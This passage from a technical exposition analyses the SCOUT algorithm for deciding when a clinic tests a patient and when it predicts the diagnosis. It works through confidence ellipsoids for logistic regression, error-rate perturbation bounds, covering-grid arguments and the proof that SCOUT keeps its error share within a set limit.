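Newer results are sharper under assumptions that the clinic doesn't meet. *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* (Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves that a bound of order $d\log(en/d) + \log(1/\delta)$ suffices for $n$ labels, however long the separator is. For three or more measurements, no bound of a smaller order can hold for all designs and separators. The result requires the contexts to be fixed before any labels arrive. Clerico and colleagues have a second bound, under a similar condition, that doesn't grow with the number of labels but covers only one round. These results could apply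 to a rule like BBQ, which chooses whom to test without using labels, if patients arrive independently. They don't cover SCOUT, whose rule uses labels to make that choice.

### Returning to an ellipsoid

A likelihood set and an ellipsoid measure distance differently, but a simple conversion makes them comparable. The negative log-likelihood curves upwards by at least $1/\kappa$ times the design matrix, so every separator in the likelihood set satisfies

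$$\|\theta - \bar\theta_t\|_{V_t} \le \sqrt{2\kappa\beta_t},$$

where $\bar\theta_t$ is the best allowed separator. (The multiple of the identity in $V_t$ varies a little between methods.) The following radii are for two measurements, 10,000 labels and $\delta' = 0.05/7$.

| Source of the radius | $S = 1$ | $S = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Faury and colleagues, as in SCOUT | 68 | 2,800 |
| Lee and colleagues, converted | 16 | 97 |
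| Clerico and colleagues, converted | 11 | 69 |

Baharav and colleagues suggest using the bounds of Lee and colleagues to remove $\kappa$ from $B_t$. A factor of $\sqrt\kappa$ remains after this conversion, but with a radius of 11, the possible error in the score of a patient with a context of length 1 still falls from 1.4 to 0.23. The projection also becomes unnecessary because finding the best allowed separator is a convex problem.

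The conversion makes the set larger than it needs to be. A clinic that keeps the original likelihood set has to find the lowest score for a new patient $x$ by solving

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ x^\top\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal L_t(\theta) - \mathcal L_t(\hat\theta_t) \le \beta_t.$$

This problem is convex, so a solver will find the answer, but the clinic must solve a new one for every patient, and each step of the search sums one term for every past label. With an ellipsoid, the clinic can compute the width directly from just the centre, the radius and a $d\times d$ matrix. For the locally weighted set of Faury and colleagues, the search is not convex, so it may miss the least favourable separator and make a patient's margin look safer than it is.

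Lee and colleagues offer a compromise, an ellipsoid that keeps the local weights:

$$\|\theta - \hat\theta_t\|^2_{H_t(\hat\theta_t)} \le 2(1+S)\big(4S^2\lambda + \beta_t\big).$$

Here $\hat\theta_t$ is the best allowed separator and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the constant in $H_t$. This could suit a clinic with a long separator, because it mainly tests patients near the boundary, where the slope is large. If $S = 5$ but the tested patients' true scores are at most 2 in absolute value, the slopes at those scores are at least 1/9.5, instead of 1/150. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) also starts from a likelihood set and relaxes it to an ellipsoid to simplify the algorithm and its analysis.

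Lee and colleagues tested both versions in simulated logistic bandit problems with two features, 10,000 rounds and separators of length 3 to 9. The algorithm lost less reward with the original likelihood set than with the ellipsoid. By the last round, the likelihood set looked much like an ellipsoid, because with many labels the log-likelihood is close to quadratic over the small region that remains.

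## From uncertainty about the separator to a bound on the error rate

A confidence ellipsoid limits how far the clinic's estimated scores can be from the true ones. The clinic also has to decide how large a margin must be before it can safely predict. The oracle policy uses the smallest threshold at which the expected error rate, $p_{\text{err}}(\theta^*, P, \tau)$, is no more than $\alpha$. The clinic cannot calculate this threshold because it knows neither the separator $\theta^*$ nor the distribution of patients $P$, so it has to estimate both and allow for the errors in its estimates.

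The quantity $p_{\text{err}}(\theta, P, \tau)$ is the error rate of the threshold rule if $\theta$ is the true separator. If the true separator is $\theta^*$ instead, a clinic that uses $\theta$ can have a very different error rate. Suppose patients are spread evenly over the unit disk and the clinic's estimate $\theta$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $\theta^*$. With a threshold of 0.6, $p_{\text{err}}$ is 9.1%, as it is for every separator of length 1, because the disk is rotationally symmetric. But the clinic predicts for 28.5% of patients and its predictions are no better than coin flips, so its actual error rate is 14.2%. The clinic can therefore rely on $p_{\text{err}}$ only if it knows that $\theta$ is close to $\theta^*$, which it can establish using the ellipsoid.

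### Comparing two separators

Suppose that two separators $\theta$ and $\theta'$ give every patient scores that differ by at most $b$. For any distribution of patients and any threshold $\tau \ge b$, Baharav and colleagues prove that

$$p_{\text{err}}(\theta, P, \tau) \le p_{\text{err}}(\theta', P, \tau - b) + b.$$

So replacing one separator with the other raises the threshold and the error rate by at most $b$ each. The error rate $p_{\text{err}}(\theta, P, \tau)$ averages the chance of error, $1/(1 + e^{|x^\top\theta|})$, over all patients, counting it as zero for those whose margin is at most $\tau$.

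By the triangle inequality, a patient's margins under the two separators also differ by at most $b$. The margin under $\theta$ is therefore at least $|x^\top\theta'| - b$, which limits the chance of error. And if the margin under $\theta$ exceeds $\tau$, the margin under $\theta'$ exceeds $\tau - b$. Together these give

$$p_{\text{err}}(\theta, P, \tau) \le \int \frac{1}{1 + e^{|x^\top\theta'| - b}}\ \mathbb 1\{|x^\top\theta'| > \tau - b\}\ P(dx).$$

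The next step removes $b$ from the exponent. The function $1/(1+e^z)$ is never steeper than 1/4, so by the mean value theorem

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{z - b}} \le \frac{1}{1+e^z} + \frac b4 \le \frac{1}{1+e^z} + b.$$

Baharav and colleagues round the slope of 1/4 up to 1, which simplifies the formulas but makes this term four times as large as necessary. Substituting it into the integral gives

$$p_{\text{err}}(\theta, P, \tau) \le p_{\text{err}}(\theta', P, \tau - b) + b\,P\big(|X^\top\theta'| > \tau - b\big).$$

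The last probability is the share of patients for whom the clinic would predict. Replacing it with 1 completes the proof.

To find $b$, the clinic uses the single bound that covers all patients, which comes from Cauchy–Schwarz and the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix:

$$b = \frac{\|\theta - \theta'\|_{V_t}}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(V_t)}}.$$

If $\theta$ is the centre of the ellipsoid and $\theta'$ is any point in it, then $b$ is at most $B_t/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(V_t)}$. If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are both arbitrary points in the ellipsoid, this bound doubles. Using one $b$ for all patients adds further slack.

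### How loose the bound is

On the disk, one can compare the bound with the exact error rate. With $\tau = 0.6$ and $b = 0.01$, numerical integration gives:

| Quantity | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Exact value for any separator of length 1 | 0.0907 |
| After lowering the threshold to 0.59 | 0.0943 |
| After adding $b/4$ for patients with a prediction | 0.0950 |
| After adding $b/4$ for all patients | 0.0968 |
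| After adding $b$ for all patients, as in the lemma | 0.1043 |

The lemma therefore bounds the error rate at 10.4%, when the true rate is 9.1%. More than half of the difference comes from rounding the slope up from 1/4 to 1. A clinic that kept the 1/4 would have a bound of 9.7% without any new data.

The lemma can hold for every distribution only if the threshold is lowered. Suppose all patients have the same context, with a score of 0.605 under $\theta$ and 0.597 under $\theta'$. At a threshold of 0.6, the clinic would predict for everyone under $\theta$ and test everyone under $\theta'$. The error rate is 35% under the first rule and zero under the second, although the scores differ by only 0.008.

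A value of 0.01 for $b$ is also very optimistic. With two measurements, $\delta = 0.05$ and tested patients spread evenly over the disk, $B_t/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(V_t)}$ would fall to 0.01 only after about 385 million labels with SCOUT's radius, or about 8 million with the smaller radius of Clerico and colleagues.

A similar argument bounds the clinic's actual error rate. Suppose the clinic uses $\theta$, and the scores under $\theta^*$ differ from its own by at most $b$. When $\tau \ge b$, every patient whose margin under $\theta$ exceeds $\tau$ has a score of the same sign under $\theta^*$, so the clinic makes the best prediction. The chance that this prediction is wrong is at most $b/4$ higher than the clinic believes. Its actual error rate is therefore at most

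$$p_{\text{err}}(\theta, P, \tau) + \frac b4,$$

or 9.3% in the example. This rules out the clinic whose estimate was at right angles to the truth, because there the scores differ by far more than 0.01.

SCOUT's safety proof instead compares the clinic's decisions with those of an oracle policy, patient by patient. This requires the clinic's threshold to be high enough that it tests everyone the oracle policy would test. The clinic must therefore convert its bounds on error rates into bounds on the threshold, after allowing for the unknown distribution of patients.

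### Estimating the distribution of patients

The clinic sees every patient's measurements, including those of patients it doesn't test, so it can learn about $P$ without labels. SCOUT stores the context from every odd-numbered round, whether or not the clinic tests that patient, so the testing rule does not bias the sample. After $t$ rounds, this gives $n = \lceil t/2\rceil$ independent contexts. The empirical distribution $\hat P_t$ gives each a weight of $1/n$.

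To estimate the error rate for a given $\theta$ and $\tau$, the clinic averages over the stored contexts:

$$p_{\text{err}}(\theta, \hat P_t, \tau) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{1+e^{|x_i^\top\theta|}}\ \mathbb 1\{|x_i^\top\theta| > \tau\}.$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1/2, since even a guess on the boundary is wrong only half the time. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded terms can be from its mean, then gives

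$$P\Big(\big|p_{\text{err}}(\theta, \hat P_t, \tau) - p_{\text{err}}(\theta, P, \tau)\big| \ge s\Big) \le 2e^{-8ns^2} \le 2e^{-4ts^2}.$$

This covers one separator, one threshold and one round. To cover every round, Baharav and colleagues give round $t$ a failure probability of $6\delta'/(\pi^2t^2)$. These probabilities add up to $\delta'$, because the sum of $1/t^2$ over all rounds is $\pi^2/6$. With probability at least $1-\delta'$, the error in the estimate is then at most

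$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(\pi^2t^2/(3\delta')\big)}{4t}} \quad\text{in every round.}$$

But the clinic chooses its separator and threshold using the data, and Hoeffding's inequality does not cover such choices. The danger is greatest for the threshold, because if the clinic picks the lowest one whose estimated error rate is within the limit, it favours thresholds whose error rates it has underestimated. The separator also depends indirectly on the stored contexts, because they affect the threshold, which affects whom the clinic tests. The bound therefore has to hold for all separators and thresholds simultaneously.

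### Covering every separator and threshold

Because there are infinitely many separators and thresholds, the proof adds up failure probabilities only over a grid of them. If the bound holds at every grid point, and every separator is close to a grid point, the perturbation lemma extends the bound to the remaining separators.

Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, shows how to build such a grid and count its points. Choose points in the unit ball one at a time, each more than $\varepsilon$ from all the earlier ones, and stop when there is no room for another. Every separator in the ball is then within $\varepsilon$ of a chosen point. Now draw a ball of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around each point. These small balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1 + \varepsilon/2$. Comparing volumes shows that the number of points is at most

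$$\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon/2}{\varepsilon/2}\right)^d = \left(\frac2\varepsilon + 1\right)^d \le \left(\frac3\varepsilon\right)^d \quad\text{for } \varepsilon \le 1.$$

Any grid needs at least $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ points, so its size must grow exponentially with the number of measurements. The thresholds between 0 and 1 need only $1/\varepsilon$ more points.

SCOUT's proof uses a spacing of $\varepsilon = 1/t^2$. With two measurements and 10,000 patients, that allows up to $9 \times 10^{24}$ pairs of a separator and a threshold. The clinic never has to construct this grid, which exists only in the proof. Its size also matters less than one might expect, because dividing the failure probability among the pairs affects only a logarithm. The resulting allowance for error is

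$$\zeta_t = \sqrt{\frac{(d+1)\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(\pi^2t^2/\delta')}{4t}}.$$

With probability at least $1 - \delta'$, the estimated error rate is within $\zeta_t$ of the true one for every pair on the grid and in every round. (The published formula allows for a factor of 3 in the number of pairs where the count gives $3^d$. Correcting this adds $(d-1)\log 3$ to the numerator and raises the values below by at most 2%.)

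The following table uses $\delta' = 0.05/7$ and shows how much each extension adds to the possible error.

| Patients | One pair, one round | One pair, all rounds | $\zeta_t$, 2 measurements | $\zeta_t$, 8 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.069 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0029 | 0.0054 | 0.0084 |

These allowances are large compared with a 5% limit. With two measurements, $\zeta_t$ exceeds 0.05 until about the 8,000th patient, so the clinic could not safely predict for anyone before then, even if it knew $\theta^*$. The allowances are this large partly because the grid is very fine. A spacing of $1/t$ would reduce the allowance at 10,000 patients from 0.045 to about 0.037, and the grid points would still be only 0.0001 apart.

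For a separator $\theta$ between grid points, let $\theta_Q$ be a grid point within $\varepsilon$ of it. Contexts have length at most 1, so the two separators give every patient scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The perturbation lemma then applies with $b = \varepsilon$. It holds for any distribution, including the empirical one:

$$p_{\text{err}}(\theta, \hat P_t, \tau) \le p_{\text{err}}(\theta_Q, \hat P_t, \tau - \varepsilon) + \varepsilon.$$

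This again needs a small change in the threshold as well as in the error rate. Under $\hat P_t$, the error rate is a step function of the threshold, with a jump at each stored patient's margin. A tiny change in $\theta$ can move a patient across the threshold, and shifting the threshold by $\varepsilon$ allows for this.

### From error rates to thresholds

Write $\tau^*(\theta, P, \alpha)$ for the smallest threshold with $p_{\text{err}}(\theta, P, \tau) \le \alpha$. The clinic can compute this for a grid separator $\theta_Q$ and its stored contexts. Suppose that $\theta_Q$ and $\theta^*$ give every patient scores within $b$ of each other, and let $\hat\tau$ be the smallest grid threshold that satisfies

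$$p_{\text{err}}(\theta_Q, \hat P_t, \hat\tau) \le \alpha.$$

The true distribution adds at most $\zeta_t$ to this error rate, so $p_{\text{err}}(\theta_Q, P, \hat\tau) \le \alpha + \zeta_t$. By the perturbation lemma, changing the separator to $\theta^*$ and raising the threshold by $b$ adds at most $b$ more:

$$p_{\text{err}}(\theta^*, P, \hat\tau + b) \le \alpha + \zeta_t + b.$$

The threshold $\hat\tau + b$ therefore meets a limit of $\alpha + \zeta_t + b$ under the true model. It cannot be lower than the smallest threshold that does, so

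$$\hat\tau \ge \tau^*(\theta^*, P, \alpha + \zeta_t + b) - b.$$

The same argument in the other direction gives

$$\hat\tau \le \tau^*(\theta^*, P, \alpha - \zeta_t - b) + b + \varepsilon,$$

where the last term comes from rounding up to a grid threshold. This is the form in which Baharav and colleagues bound the error in the threshold. Each source of uncertainty changes the error limit, and the uncertainty about the separator also changes the threshold directly.

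The lower bound on its own is not enough, because $\hat\tau$ could be below the oracle threshold. To prevent this, the clinic can subtract the allowances from the limit before it computes the threshold, and add $b$ afterwards. Applying the lower bound to the reduced limit then gives

$$\tau^*_Q(\theta_Q, \hat P_t, \alpha - \zeta_t - b) + b \ \ge\ \tau^*(\theta^*, P, \alpha),$$

where $\tau^*_Q$ means the smallest threshold on the grid. Since the clinic does not know where in the ellipsoid $\theta^*$ lies, Baharav and colleagues use $b = 2B_t/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(V_t)}$ here, which covers any two points in it. If the reduced limit is negative, no threshold can meet it and the clinic has to test everyone.

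For example, on the disk with a limit of 10%, $b = 0.01$ and $\zeta_t = 0.002$ (slightly more than its value after ten million patients), the oracle threshold is 0.575. The clinic calculates the threshold for a limit of 8.8% and adds 0.01. If its estimates are exactly right, the result is 0.617, and the clinic tests 73% of patients instead of the oracle policy's 69%. If its estimates are as unfavourable as the bounds allow, the threshold can reach 0.662, and a clinic using a separator of length 1 then tests 78%.

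### How much a lower limit raises the threshold

The arguments so far hold for any distribution of patients, so the clinic's threshold is at least as high as the oracle threshold without any assumption about $P$. To show that it is not much higher, Baharav and colleagues assume that the density of contexts lies between two positive constants everywhere in the unit ball:

$$0 < m \le P(x) \le M.$$

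The lower bound limits how far the threshold rises when the clinic reduces its error limit from $\alpha$ to $\alpha - \gamma$. Without it, even a small reduction could require a much higher threshold. For example, if no patients had margins between 0.6 and 0.8, a clinic with a threshold of 0.6 would have to raise it past 0.8 to remove any errors.

Consider what happens when the threshold rises from $\tau^*$ to $\tau^* + \lambda$. The clinic starts testing the patients whose margins lie between these two values. Their contexts form two thin slabs of the ball, one on each side of the boundary. At distance $u$ from the centre, a cross-section of the ball is itself a ball with one dimension fewer and radius $\sqrt{1-u^2}$. The volume of the slabs is therefore

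$$2V_{d-1}\int_{\tau^*}^{\tau^*+\lambda}(1-u^2)^{(d-1)/2}\,du,$$

where $V_{d-1}$ is the volume of the unit ball in $d-1$ dimensions.

The cross-sections shrink to nothing as $u$ approaches 1, so the argument has to keep the threshold away from 1. Let $\bar\tau = (1+\tau^*)/2$, halfway between the oracle threshold and 1. As long as $\tau^* + \lambda \le \bar\tau$, the share of patients in the slabs is at least

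$$c\,\lambda, \qquad\text{where}\quad c = 2m\,V_{d-1}(1-\bar\tau^2)^{(d-1)/2}.$$

A prediction for any of these patients would be wrong with probability at least $1/(1+e)$, so testing them lowers the error rate by at least $c\lambda/(1+e)$. Setting this equal to $\gamma$ gives

$$\tau^*(\theta^*, P, \alpha - \gamma) \le \tau^*(\theta^*, P, \alpha) + \frac{(1+e)\,\gamma}{c},$$

provided that $\gamma$ is small enough for the new threshold to stay below $\bar\tau$. The threshold therefore rises at most in proportion to the reduction in the limit.

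Baharav and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different constant. They express the volume of the slabs through a beta distribution, whose cumulative distribution function $F$ is concave here. The share of a uniform ball with margin at most $u$ is $F(u^2)$, and their bound is

$$\tau^*(\theta^*, P, \alpha - \gamma) \le \tau^*(\theta^*, P, \alpha) + \frac{(1+e)\,\gamma}{m\,V_d\,C_1}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{\tau^*}{2}\Big(1 - F(\bar\tau^2)\Big).$$

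For the disk with a 10% limit, the constants differ considerably:

| Calculation | Largest rise in the threshold, for small $\gamma$ |
|---|---|
| Exact | $2.7\,\gamma$ |
| Direct bound from the cross-sections | $4.7\,\gamma$ |
| Published bound | $114\,\gamma$ |

Lowering the limit from 10% to 9% actually raises the threshold from 0.575 to 0.602. The direct bound allows a rise to 0.622. The published one does not apply to a reduction this large, since its conditions require $\gamma$ to be below about 0.0025. (In deriving one of these conditions, the proof evaluates $F$ at the thresholds instead of at their squares. This affects the permitted range of $\gamma$ but not the proportionality, and on the disk a different condition sets the limit.)

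The upper density bound $M$ limits how many patients the clinic tests unnecessarily when its threshold is slightly too high. The cross-section through the centre is the largest, so the slabs of thickness $\lambda$ contain at most a share $2MV_{d-1}\lambda$ of patients. On the disk, this bound is $1.27\,\lambda$, so a threshold that is 0.01 too high leads to extra tests for at most 1.3% of patients. Without an upper density bound, a tenth of all patients could have the same margin just above the oracle threshold, and the clinic would test them all if its threshold were slightly higher.

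Baharav and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for patient data with continuous measurements, and it allows distributions such as a Gaussian cut off at the edge of the ball. However, $M/m$ can be large. For such a Gaussian centred at zero, it is 1.6 when the standard deviation in each direction is 1, but about 260 when the standard deviation is 0.3. The assumption excludes yes-or-no symptoms, whose values have no density, and contexts with a constant entry, which is the usual way to give a logistic model a baseline risk. The clinic does not need to know $m$ or $M$, because neither appears in the threshold it computes.

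## The SCOUT testing rule and why it is safe

SCOUT, short for "Safe Contextual Online Understanding with Thresholds", tests a patient whenever the estimated margin is at or below a threshold $\tau_t$, which the clinic recalculates every round. The clinic sets $\tau_t$ by estimating the oracle threshold and raising the estimate to account for uncertainty. With high probability, $\tau_t$ is high enough that SCOUT tests every patient the oracle policy would test.

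### The algorithm

In round $t$, the clinic of Baharav and colleagues takes these steps:

1. A patient arrives with context $X_t$. In rounds 1 and 2, the clinic tests.
2. From round 3 on, it calculates $\theta_t^L$, the centre of the ellipsoid for logistic labels, and the threshold $\tau_t$.
3. It tests if $|X_t^\top\theta_t^L| \le \tau_t$ and outputs the result. Otherwise it predicts "sick" if the estimated score is positive and "healthy" if it is negative.
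4. It stores data for later rounds. What it stores depends on whether $t$ is odd or even.

| Round | Patient tested | Patient not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | Context goes to the estimate of the patient distribution | Context goes to the estimate of the patient distribution |
| Even | Context and label go to the estimate of the separator | Nothing stored |

The clinic thus pays for tests in odd rounds and outputs their results, but never uses those labels, about half of the total, to estimate the separator.

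Baharav and colleagues split the data to keep the two estimates independent. Some dependence remains, because the contexts from odd rounds affect the threshold, which affects whom the clinic tests in later even rounds. But the safety proof does not need independent estimates, because the ellipsoid is valid even if the clinic uses past data to choose whom to test, and the bound on the estimated error rates covers every separator and threshold on a grid, however the clinic chooses them. The proof would still hold if the clinic used all its labels to estimate the separator and all its contexts to estimate the distribution.

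### The threshold and its corrections

Write

$$b_t = \frac{B_t}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(V_t)}}$$

for the most by which any patient's score can differ between the centre of the ellipsoid and another point in it. Here $B_t$ is the ellipsoid's radius. The threshold is

$$\tau_t = \tau^*\Big(\theta_t^L,\ \hat P_t,\ \alpha_t - \zeta_t - 2b_t - \varepsilon_t\Big) + 3b_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t = \frac{1}{t^2}.$$

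$\tau^*(\theta, P, a)$ is the smallest threshold with $p_{\text{err}}(\theta, P, \tau) \le a$. For the stored contexts $\hat P_t$, the clinic can calculate it by sorting. It lists the contexts from the largest estimated margin to the smallest and adds up their chances of error, stopping before the total exceeds $a$ times the number of contexts. The threshold is the margin of the first context left out. This procedure applies the oracle policy's knapsack method to past patients.

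Without corrections, the clinic would use the threshold $\tau^*(\theta_t^L, \hat P_t, \alpha)$. Each correction either lowers the target error rate used to compute $\tau^*$ or raises the resulting threshold.

The reduced target $\alpha_t$ allows for bad luck, which often takes even the oracle policy over its limit. It is

$$\alpha_t = \max\left(0,\ \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2t^2/\delta')}{2t}}\right), \qquad \delta' = \frac\delta7.$$

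With $\delta = 0.05$, the reduced targets are:

| Round | Target for a 5% limit | Target for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| 100,000 | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.6% | 9.6% |

The term $\zeta_t$ covers the error from estimating the distribution of patients from a sample.

The terms in $b_t$ cover the error in the separator. The perturbation lemma requires the clinic to subtract $2b_t$ from the target and add $2b_t$ to the threshold. The clinic adds a third $b_t$ outside $\tau^*$ because it compares the threshold with the new patient's estimated margin, which can also be wrong by $b_t$.

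The grid term $\varepsilon_t$ appears because the bound $\zeta_t$ holds only for separators on the grid, and $\theta_t^L$ usually lies between grid points. At round 1,000, the term is one millionth.

Suppose that patients are spread evenly over the unit disk, the limit is 10%, and late in a long run $\alpha_t = 9.85\%$, $\zeta_t = 0.002$ and $b_t = 0.01$. If the estimates happen to be exactly right, the corrections raise the threshold as follows:

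| Correction | Target | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None (oracle policy) | 10% | 0.575 |
| Reduce the target to $\alpha_t$ | 9.85% | 0.579 |
| Subtract $\zeta_t$ | 9.65% | 0.584 |
| Subtract $2b_t$ | 7.65% | 0.641 |
| Add $3b_t$ | 7.65% | 0.671 |

The clinic tests about 78% of patients at this threshold, compared with 69% under the oracle policy. Most of the difference is due to uncertainty about the separator.

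### When the target is negative

In early rounds, the allowances add up to more than $\alpha_t$, so the target inside $\tau^*$ is negative and $\tau^*$ is undefined. The maximum with zero in the formula for $\alpha_t$ doesn't prevent this, because the allowances are subtracted afterward.

The sensible reading is that the clinic tests everyone while the target is negative. Setting $\tau^* = 1$ does this, because no margin exceeds 1. Testing everyone is safe because the clinic makes no errors. Replacing a negative target with zero would not be enough to justify the proof, because $\tau^*$ would then be the largest margin among the stored contexts, which may be well below 1 if patients with large margins are rare.

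These early rounds can last a long time. With two measurements per patient, a 10% limit, $\delta = 0.05$ and patients spread evenly over the disk, the reduced target $\alpha_t$ becomes positive at about the 970th patient, and $\alpha_t - \zeta_t$ at about the 6,050th. But with SCOUT's published radius, the whole target becomes positive only after about 27 million patients, and the terms added outside $\tau^*$ keep the threshold above 1 until about the 38 millionth. With the smaller radius of Clerico and colleagues, the first prediction could come after about 900,000 patients.

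### Avoiding a search over the ellipsoid

A more direct pessimistic rule would consider every separator $\theta$ in the ellipsoid and test the patient if an oracle policy that believed in $\theta$ would test. The clinic would have to find out whether any $\theta$ in the ellipsoid satisfies

$$|X_t^\top\theta| \le \tau^*(\theta, \hat P_t, a)$$

for a suitably reduced target $a$. The left-hand side is easy to bound, since the range of scores over an ellipsoid has a closed form. The right-hand side is harder because each candidate $\theta$ puts the stored contexts in a different order and gives a different threshold. Under $\hat P_t$, the threshold can even jump when $\theta$ changes slightly. The clinic would need to repeat this search for every patient.

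SCOUT avoids the search because the perturbation lemma limits how much the threshold can vary over the ellipsoid. The clinic calculates $\tau^*$ only at the centre and adds a margin large enough to cover every other point. Besides the estimate, it needs one sorted list and the smallest eigenvalue of a $d \times d$ matrix, and the same threshold applies to any patient who arrives in that round. The disadvantage is that $b_t$ is the cruder bound on the score, and it is the same for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of patient.

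*No-Regret Safety*, the ICML 2025 workshop version of the work by Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, describes a threshold computed "over $\theta$ in the confidence set", while the May 2026 revision gives the formula at the centre. The approach and the guarantee are the same in substance, although the wording suggests a different calculation. Both versions combine a confidence ellipsoid with separate data for the separator and the patient distribution. Both guarantee that the error share stays within the limit with high probability, with excess tests of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors.

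### SCOUT tests whenever the oracle policy tests

The safety proof compares SCOUT with an oracle policy that knows $\theta^*$ and $P$ and aims for $\alpha_t$ instead of $\alpha$. In round $t$ its threshold is

$$\tau_t^\circ = \tau^*(\theta^*, P, \alpha_t).$$

Since $\alpha_t$ is below $\alpha$, this policy tests everyone whom the ordinary oracle policy tests, and some others.

Two events have to hold for the comparison. The ellipsoid must contain $\theta^*$ in every round, and the estimated error rates must be within $\zeta_t$ of the true ones at every grid point in every round. Under these conditions, SCOUT's threshold satisfies

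$$\tau_t \ge \tau_t^\circ + b_t.$$

If the target inside $\tau^*$ is negative, SCOUT tests everyone and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let $a_t$ be that target and let $\hat\tau$ be the threshold that the clinic calculates for it, before it adds $3b_t + \varepsilon_t$. At $\hat\tau$, the estimated error rate for $\theta_t^L$ is at most $a_t$. The proof replaces each estimate with the truth and keeps track of how much the threshold and the error rate can rise:

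| Replacement | Added to the threshold | Added to the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_t^L$ by the nearest grid separator | $\varepsilon_t$ | $\varepsilon_t$ |
| The threshold by the next grid value | $\varepsilon_t$ | 0 |
| The stored contexts by the true distribution | 0 | $\zeta_t$ |
| The grid separator by $\theta^*$ | $b_t + \varepsilon_t$ | $b_t + \varepsilon_t$ |

The last row uses the fact that $\theta_t^L$ is the centre of the ellipsoid. Its scores differ from those of $\theta^*$ by at most $b_t$, and the grid separator is within $\varepsilon_t$ of it.

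At the threshold $\hat\tau + b_t + 3\varepsilon_t$, the true error rate is therefore at most

$$a_t + \zeta_t + b_t + 2\varepsilon_t = \alpha_t - b_t + \varepsilon_t \le \alpha_t.$$

The smallest threshold that achieves $\alpha_t$ under the true model cannot be higher than this one, so $\tau_t^\circ \le \hat\tau + b_t + 3\varepsilon_t$. Since $\tau_t = \hat\tau + 3b_t + \varepsilon_t$,

$$\tau_t \ge \tau_t^\circ + 2b_t - 2\varepsilon_t \ge \tau_t^\circ + b_t.$$

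The last step holds because $b_t$ is far larger than $2/t^2$ from round 3 on.

Baharav and colleagues allow $2b_t$ for the final replacement because they let the grid separator lie anywhere in the ellipsoid. If the grid separator is next to the centre, about $b_t$ is enough. A clinic could therefore subtract $b_t$ instead of $2b_t$ from the target and add $2b_t$ instead of $3b_t$ afterwards, with slightly larger grid terms. In the example on the disk, this would lower the threshold from 0.671 to 0.632 and the share of patients tested from 78% to 75%.

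Now suppose the oracle policy aimed at $\alpha_t$ tests a patient, so the true margin is at most $\tau_t^\circ$. The estimated margin exceeds the true one by at most $b_t$, which gives

$$|X_t^\top\theta_t^L| \le |X_t^\top\theta^*| + b_t \le \tau_t^\circ + b_t \le \tau_t.$$

SCOUT therefore tests this patient too.

If SCOUT predicts instead, the estimated margin exceeds $\tau_t$ and therefore $b_t$, so every separator in the ellipsoid gives the score the same sign. Since $\theta^*$ is in the ellipsoid, SCOUT makes the same prediction as the oracle policy.

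This leaves four possible combinations of decisions, one of which the argument has excluded:

| Oracle policy aimed at $\alpha_t$ | SCOUT | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | Both output the true label |
| Tests | Predicts | Cannot happen |
| Predicts | Tests | SCOUT is right, the oracle policy may be wrong |
| Predicts | Predicts | Both make the same prediction |

SCOUT is therefore wrong only when this oracle policy is wrong too. Let $W_n$ be the number of wrong outputs SCOUT produces for the first $n$ patients, and $W_n^\circ$ the number the oracle policy would produce. Then $W_n \le W_n^\circ$ in every round. The clinic cannot observe either number, but it only needs a bound on $W_n^\circ$.

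### Bounding the errors over the whole run

The thresholds $\tau_t^\circ$ do not depend on the data, so whether the oracle policy errs on a patient depends only on that patient's context and label. Its errors in different rounds are therefore independent, and in round $t$ it errs with probability at most $\alpha_t$.

The proof has to bound the expected number of errors up to round $n$ by $n\alpha_n$, which works only if no earlier target $\alpha_t$ was higher than $\alpha_n$. This condition holds because the sequence $\alpha_t$ never falls. The amount subtracted from $\alpha$ is the square root of $\log(2t^2/\delta')/(2t)$, which shrinks as $t$ grows whenever $2t^2/\delta'$ is greater than $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Since $\delta'$ is at most 1/7, that is true from the first round. The target therefore stays at zero for a while and then rises towards $\alpha$. Baharav and colleagues justify the step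 by calling the sequence "decreasing", which would make it invalid, but the proof is correct once that word is changed to "non-decreasing".

If $\alpha_n$ is zero, the oracle policy has tested everyone so far and made no errors. If it is positive, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P(W_n^\circ > \alpha n) \le \exp\big(-2n(\alpha - \alpha_n)^2\big) = \frac{\delta'}{2n^2}.$$

The formula for $\alpha_t$ comes from this calculation. Its logarithm contains $t^2$ so that the failure probabilities of all rounds have a finite sum:

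$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{\delta'}{2n^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{12}\,\delta' \approx 0.82\,\delta'.$$

Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta'$, the oracle policy with target $\alpha_t$ keeps its error share at or below $\alpha$ in every round, unlike the ordinary oracle policy.

The proof leaves some slack because it uses only the current target $\alpha_n$, although the earlier targets were lower. When $n$ is large, the average reduction up to round $n$ is nearly twice the reduction in round $n$ itself, so a clinic could subtract only slightly more than half as much in late rounds.

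### The good event and the split of δ

Baharav and colleagues collect the conditions for their proofs into a good event $G$ with four parts:

- The ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$ in every round.
- The estimated error rates are within $\zeta_t$ of the true ones at every grid point in every round.
- The clinic collects enough labels for the separator, which after an initial period means at least $p^*t/3$ by round $t$.
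- The smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix grows in proportion to $t$ after the initial period.

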